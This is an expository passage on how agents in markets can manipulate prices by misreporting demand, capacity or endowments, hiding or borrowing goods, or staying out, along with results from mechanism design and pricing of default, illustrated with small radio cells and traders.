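*Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* (2026) studies how prices adjust in markets for chores. Chores are burdensome tasks, and agents tend to understate their capacity for them.

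## Checking whether agents can manipulate the market

In the market for small cells, each cell truthfully reports its demand for users at the given price. This is reasonable if the cell's own demand hardly affects the price. But when there are only a few cells, a cell can move the price in its favour by misreporting its demand. Agents can also misreport what they own when trade begins.

### How one trader moves the price

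Suppose trader 1 has 10 units of one good and trader 2 has 10 units of another. Each gets a utility of √(x × y) from x units of the first good and y units of the second. Traders with these Cobb-Douglas preferences spend half their wealth on each good, whatever the prices. If both state their demand honestly, the goods trade one for one and each trader ends up with 5 units of each good.

If trader 1 claims that it wants to spend 80 percent of its wealth on its own good, the price of that good rises from 1 to 2.5 units of the other. Trader 1 then sells only 2 units but still gets 5 in return, so it ends with (8, 5), which is as good for it as 6.3 units of each. Trader 2 is left with (2, 5).

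Trader 2 can use the same trick. If both claim 80 percent, the price returns to 1, and each keeps 8 units of its own good and gets 2 of the other. Each trader values that the same as 4 units of each good. Both would be better off if both were honest, but if only one becomes honest, it ends up with only 5 units of its own good and 2 of the other.

Leonid Hurwicz pointed out in 1972 that honest reports in such a market are not always a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no agent gains by deviating alone. *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games* (Thomson, 1979) states his later theorem that, with two traders and two goods, the possible equilibrium outcomes are all those in which neither trader exchanges more than it truly wants at the resulting price. At a price of 1, the traders can therefore exchange any amount from 0 units to the honest outcome of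 5.

### Misstating capacity to change the price

A cell that sells users can gain by overstating its capacity. In the previous section's example, cell X can serve 2 or 6 users with equal probability, cell Y can always serve 6, and each cell earns 1 per user it serves. Suppose X starts with all 8 users and the cells pay each other real money. At a price of 0.6 per user, an honest X keeps 2 users and sells 6, earning 2 + 3.6 = 5.6.

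If X instead claims that it can always serve three, the cells demand nine users in total at a price of 0.6. The price has to rise to 1 before Y gives one up. X then sells five users at 1 each and serves 2.5 of its other three on average, for a total of 7.5. It loses 0.1 on the extra user it keeps but gains 2 from the higher price on the five it sells. Y's profit falls from 2.4 to zero, and on half the nights one user goes without service. Making cells bear the loss from users they can't serve doesn't prevent this kind of overstating.

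Buyers have the opposite motive. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues, 2013) gives an example, restated here with two users and two cells. The smaller cell can serve one user and would earn 1.1 from either. The larger cell can serve both and would earn 2 from each. An auctioneer starts each user's price at zero and raises it until the cells no longer compete for that user. If both cells are honest, each user costs 1.1 and the larger cell buys both, for a profit of 1.8. If the larger cell pretends it can serve only one particular user, the smaller cell takes the other, both prices stay at zero, and the larger cell earns 2. The cells' total earnings before payments fall from 4 to 3.1.

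In two special cases, agents can't gain by misreporting their values, a result Babaioff and colleagues credit to Gul and Stacchetti. One is when every agent wants at most one item, because the lowest market-clearing prices then equal the VCG payments. The other is when an item's value to an agent never depends on what else the agent gets.

An allocator can also prevent manipulation by fixing the rates of exchange in advance. *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Jackson and Barbera, 1995) shows that honesty is a dominant strategy only under rules that limit agents to trading in a limited number of preset proportions. Suppose the allocator fixes the rate at 2 units of the second good for 1 of the first, and the trader that wants to exchange less decides the amount. Trader 2 wants to give up 5 units of the second good for 2.5 of the first, while trader 1 would like to exchange twice as much. Trader 1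 ends up with 7.5 units of the first good and 5 of the second, and trader 2 with 2.5 of the first and 5 of the second. Neither gains by lying, but both would prefer to trade a little more at a rate slightly better for trader 2, which the rule forbids.

### How much misreporting can cost

Babaioff and colleagues prove that the final assignment in every Nash equilibrium is worth at least a quarter of the best possible one, however few agents there are. Their theorem requires the items to be gross substitutes and the agents to have enough money that their budgets and endowments don't affect the outcome. The second condition excludes cells that can pay only with the users they start with. The theorem also assumes that no agent bids in a way that could make it pay more for its items than they are worth to it.

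The last condition rules out the worst kind of overstating. Suppose two cells want the same user, who would earn the first cell 1 and the second cell 0.01. If the second cell bids 10, the first can't profit by outbidding it and may as well bid nothing. The second cell then gets the user for free, and neither cell gains by changing its bid, although 99 percent of the possible value is lost. If agents take a limited risk, so that they might pay up to 1 + γ times what their items are worth to them, the guaranteed share falls to

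1 / (4 + 2γ).

This is one sixth when γ is 1.

A quarter may be too pessimistic, since the worst example that Babaioff and colleagues give without overbidding loses half the value. In it, two cells each earn almost 2 from their favourite user and 1 from the other, and their favourites differ. Each bids 1 for the user it likes less and nothing for its favourite, so each gets the user it likes less for free. Switching would earn a cell slightly less than 1 extra, but it would have to pay 1. This outcome is also an equilibrium under VCG payments, even though honesty is a dominant strategy there. However, the market always has at least one equilibrium that loses no value.

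The guarantee of a quarter still holds if agents know only the distribution of one another's values. It holds even if these values are correlated, as they are for cells with the same weather, provided that agents can state what every combination of items is worth to them. If they can only bid on each item separately, the proof requires independent values.

### Why manipulation fades in large markets

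Suppose there are n traders of each kind in the first example, and only one trader lies. The table shows what share of its wealth the liar should claim to want to spend on its own good, and how many units of each good would be worth as much to it as what it ends up with. An honest trader gets 5 units of each good.

| Traders of each kind | Best claim | Equivalent units of each good |
|---|---|---|
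| 1 | As close to 100% as possible | Nearly 7.07 |
| 2 | 63% | 5.18 |
| 10 | 53% | 5.006 |
| 100 | 50.3% | 5.00006 |

With ten traders of each kind, lying gains a trader about 0.1 percent, which is probably too little to justify the effort of working out the best lie. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) proves that the gain goes to zero if the market grows by replication, as it does here. It also goes to zero if the growing market approaches one in which equilibrium prices respond continuously to small changes in the economy.

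A small change in reported demand can make the price jump, even in a large market. Suppose there are a thousand copies each of X and Y, and each X starts with eight users. Honest demand equals supply at any price between 0.5 and 1. If the market would otherwise settle at 0.6, a single X that claims one extra user pushes the price to 1 and gains 1.9, just as in the small market.

This is consistent with the result on replication because, according to Thomson, Postlewaite and Roberts implicitly assume optimistic traders, who judge each report by the best outcome it could lead to. An honest X could have got a price of 1 and earned 8, so by this standard it doesn't gain by lying, but an X that expects a price of 0.6 does.

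Azevedo and Budish define a weaker requirement, strategy-proofness in the large, that also applies outside ordinary markets, for example to matching students with schools. It assumes that an agent knows only that the other reports are independent draws from some distribution in which every report is possible. In a large enough market, honest reporting must come arbitrarily close to being the agent's best choice. This uncertainty helps in the example because, if the other cells' demands vary independently, total demand is rarely so close to supply that one extra claim moves the price from 0.6 to 1. Cells that share weather don't have independent demands.

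Whether agents can manipulate the market depends on how many of them compete for the same items. A phone network may have thousands of cells, but if only two or three are close enough to serve a given user, each can still influence that user's price.

### Hiding part of an endowment

Traders can also misstate what they own. Suppose the two traders report their preferences honestly, but trader 1 declares only 6 of its 10 units and hides the other 4. The market treats trader 1 as having 6 units, so trader 1 sells 3 and keeps 3. Trader 2 still spends half its wealth, which is 5 units of its own good. With the 4 hidden units included, trader 1 ends up with (7, 5).

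If trader 1 instead declares 14 units, the market allocation has it sell 7 and keep 7. It receives 5 units of the other good, as before. If it has to deliver all 7 units it sold, it ends up with only (3, 5). If it could deliver just 3 and leave trader 2 short by 4, it would end up with (7, 5).

| Trader 1 declares | It sells | It ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 5 | (5, 5) |
| 6, hiding 4 | 3 | (7, 5) |
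| 14, delivering in full | 7 | (3, 5) |
| 14, delivering only 3 | 7 | (7, 5) |

In this example, enforcing delivery therefore removes the gain from overstating but does not deter hiding. If both traders hide 4 units, they exchange 3 for 3, and each ends up with 7 units of its own good and 3 of the other's, which is as good as having 4.6 of each. Both are worse off than if both had been honest, but either would be even worse off if it alone were honest.

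Hidden goods may spoil or be hard to use later. Trader 1 gains by hiding goods only if it can recover more than half of them, so it would not destroy any of its stock. With other preferences, a trader can gain by destroying goods. Thomson mentions destroyed crops and false reports of oil reserves as well-known examples of manipulating endowments.

Switching to a different efficient rule doesn't help. Postlewaite proved in 1979 that a trader can gain by hiding under every rule that is Pareto optimal and leaves each trader at least as well off as with its own endowment, as *Manipulation via Withholding* (Yi, 1991) reports. Thomson later extended this to traders who recover only part of what they hide. Yi shows that both results hold even for rules that leave some traders worse off than before. For indivisible goods, such as whole users, *Some Characterizations of TTC in Multiple-Object Exchange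 Problems* (Coreno, 2024) shows that no rule that always chooses an outcome in the core can prevent hiding. An outcome is in the core if no group of agents could do better by trading only among themselves.

These theorems are consistent with the earlier result that VCG payments remove the motive to hide capacity. A buyer that makes those payments brings in money from outside the group of suppliers, whereas the traders here can only redistribute what they own.

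### Claims that agents have to show

*Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Hurwicz, Maskin and Postlewaite, 1995) considers an allocator that doesn't know the agents' endowments but needs a plan they can always carry out. The allocator's rule can't depend on the true endowments, but the reports an agent can make may depend on what it owns. For example, the allocator could require every trader to put the goods it claims on a table. Trader 1 can then declare 6 or 10 units, but not 14, because it doesn't own that many. It can still hide some of its stock, but the plan will never require goods that don't exist.

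This safeguard fails for capacity that doesn't exist yet, such as the energy a small cell will harvest tomorrow. If the allocator accepts only the energy already in the battery, it can't assign users based on the coming harvest. If it waits until after the harvest, the cells can prove how much energy they have, but it's too late for them to agree in advance on who will take over users when one of them runs short of energy.

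### Borrowing to look richer

Even when goods exist, showing them doesn't prove that the agent owns them. Suppose trader 1 borrows 10 units of the second good from an outsider and enters the market with (10, 10), while trader 2 still has (0, 10). With more of the second good available, the price of the first rises from 1 to 2. Trader 1 sells 2.5 units of its own good for 5 of the other, which gives it (7.5, 15). After returning the 10 borrowed units, it has (7.5, 5) instead of the (5, 5) it would have had without borrowing. In this example, borrowing leaves trader 1 better off as long as the lender charges less than about 17 percent interest.

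Thomson (2010), in *Borrowing-proofness of the Lindahl rule in Kolm triangle economies*, notes that if nobody can check what an agent owns, exaggerating has the same effect as borrowing. Trader 1 could claim to have 10 units of the second good when it has none. It would again be assigned a trade of 2.5 units of the first good for 5 of the second. Enforcing delivery can't expose this lie, because trader 1 never has to deliver the good it lied about. Similarly, a manufacturer may get a lower price from a supplier by claiming that it can make most of the parts itself.

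Thomson suggests asking for proof of ownership. This stops agents from claiming goods they don't have. To also stop them from borrowing goods to show as their own, the proof has to distinguish goods they own from goods they must return, which a count of the goods can't do.

In *Borrowing-proofness*, Thomson shows that this weakness extends beyond Walrasian markets. If an efficient rule leaves every agent at least as well off as with its own endowment, it cannot always prevent agents from gaining by borrowing or exaggerating. Thomson (2024) returns to the same problem in *On the manipulability of allocation rules through endowment augmentation*.

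The 2010 paper is about people who contribute to a shared good, such as a park, and pay individual prices for it. They never gain by borrowing goods as long as they want more of the shared good when they become richer, but they can gain by hiding goods. Thomson considers hiding the greater worry here, partly because people can hide goods on their own but need a willing lender to borrow them.

### Staying out of the market

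An agent can manipulate the market without making any false claim. *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (Thomson, 2012) gives an example with three traders and two goods. Traders 1 and 2 each own 100 units of each good, and trader 3 owns 140 of each. When all three take part, the goods trade one for one, and traders 1 and 2 each sell 40 units of the first good, ending up with 60 units of the first and 140 of the second.

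Now suppose trader 2 stays out of the market. With only one seller left, the price of the first good doubles. Trader 1 sells 42.5 units for 85 and ends up with (57.5, 185). If trader 1 then pools these goods with trader 2's untouched endowment and the two split the total equally, each has (78.75, 142.5). That is more of both goods than before, and the gain comes from trader 3.

The allocator can verify every report in this example and find nothing wrong. Thomson shows that traders can also gain by merging their endowments under one name, or by giving part of an endowment to an outsider who trades on their behalf. To detect such arrangements, the allocator would have to know who deals with whom outside the market. An owner of several radio cells wouldn't need an agreement, because it could keep one cell out of the market.

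### Putting a price on broken promises

An allocator can let the price account for false claims instead of trying to stop every one. *Default and Punishment in General Equilibrium* (Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik, 2005) models markets in which people sell promises they may not keep. All promises of the same type go into a pool, much as banks bundle mortgages, and every buyer receives the same share of what the sellers deliver. Sellers who fall short suffer a penalty, which in the earlier *Default and Efficiency in a General Equilibrium Model with Incomplete Markets* is proportional to the shortfall.

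If a delivered unit is worth 1 to buyers and they expect sellers to deliver 80 percent of what they promise, buyers will pay 0.8 per promised unit. The price in turn affects how much sellers promise, and therefore what share of it they can deliver. In equilibrium, sellers deliver exactly the share that buyers expect.

We can work this out for many identical sellers, each with a random capacity spread evenly between 0 and 10. Producing costs them nothing. The penalty is λ for each missing unit, and it hurts the seller without benefiting anyone else, as a loss of reputation might. At a price of π, the earlier formula for the best report gives a promise of

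r = 10 × π / λ.

A seller that promises r units, up to 10, delivers a share of 1 − r/20 on average. Setting the price equal to this share gives

π = 2λ / (2λ + 1).

This holds if the penalty λ is at least 0.5. If the penalty is smaller, sellers promise more than they can ever deliver, and the price falls until it equals λ, at which point they gain nothing by promising more.

| Penalty per missing unit | Price per promised unit | Units promised | Average delivery | Seller's average profit |
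|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The buyers break even in every row, so the sellers' profit is the entire gain from trade. It is highest when the penalty is 0.5. With a penalty of 0.1, sellers deliver just as much, but they lose most of their revenue to penalties on promises they could never have kept. With a penalty of 4, they keep almost 90 percent of their promises but leave more than half of their capacity unused. These profits would differ if the penalty were a fine paid to the buyers, who would then pay more for each promise.

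Dubey and colleagues give another reason for leniency in *Default in a General Equilibrium Model with Incomplete Markets*, an earlier version of their paper. A milder penalty can make everyone better off by spreading risk more widely. Suppose the only contract on sale promises one unit of power tomorrow, whatever the weather. A solar farm can produce 10 units on a sunny day and 2 on a windy one. If the penalty is severe, it will promise only 2. If the penalty is mild, it may promise 10 and deliver only 2 on windy days. This can suit a buyer with its own wind turbines, which needs extra power mainly on sunny days. The buyer in effect gets a contingent commodity, meaning power whose delivery depends on the weather, at a price that reflects the expected defaults.

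In a pool, however, reliable sellers receive less than their promises are worth, because the price depends on the overall delivery rate. Suppose half the promises come from sellers who always deliver and half from sellers who deliver 50 percent. The price is then 0.75. If the unreliable sellers double their promises, the overall delivery rate and the price both fall to two thirds. If the reliable sellers' costs are 0.7 per unit, they will leave, and the price will drop to 0.5. Dubey and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still exists when unreliable sellers crowd out reliable ones in this way, but it can be inefficient.

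Buyers can reduce the problem by paying less per unit for larger promises. In *Consumer default with complete markets* (Mateos Planas and Seccia, 2014), loans of different sizes have different default rates and therefore different prices. One of our sellers would get 0.5 per unit for a promise of 10 and 0.25 for a promise of 20. Both bring in 5, so the seller gains nothing by doubling its claim, even without a penalty. But if it promised 5 units to each of four buyers who didn't know about one another, each would pay 0.75 per unit, and the seller would collect 15. The allocator therefore has to see all of a seller's promises to price any of them correctly.

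Buyers' beliefs can also prevent a useful contract from being traded. If nobody has ever sold a certain promise, buyers may expect sellers not to deliver and offer nothing for it, so nobody starts selling it. Dubey and colleagues define equilibrium to exclude such unfounded pessimism. Traders can then choose among contracts with different penalties, much as the electricity users in an earlier section named the highest penalty they would accept.

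An allocator that buys in such a market can use the price to plan. If a promised unit costs 0.8 and a certain one costs 1, the allocator should expect about 80 percent of the promised units it buys to arrive. This is only an average, as with the ten factories in an earlier section, and sellers that have the same weather may all fall short at once.
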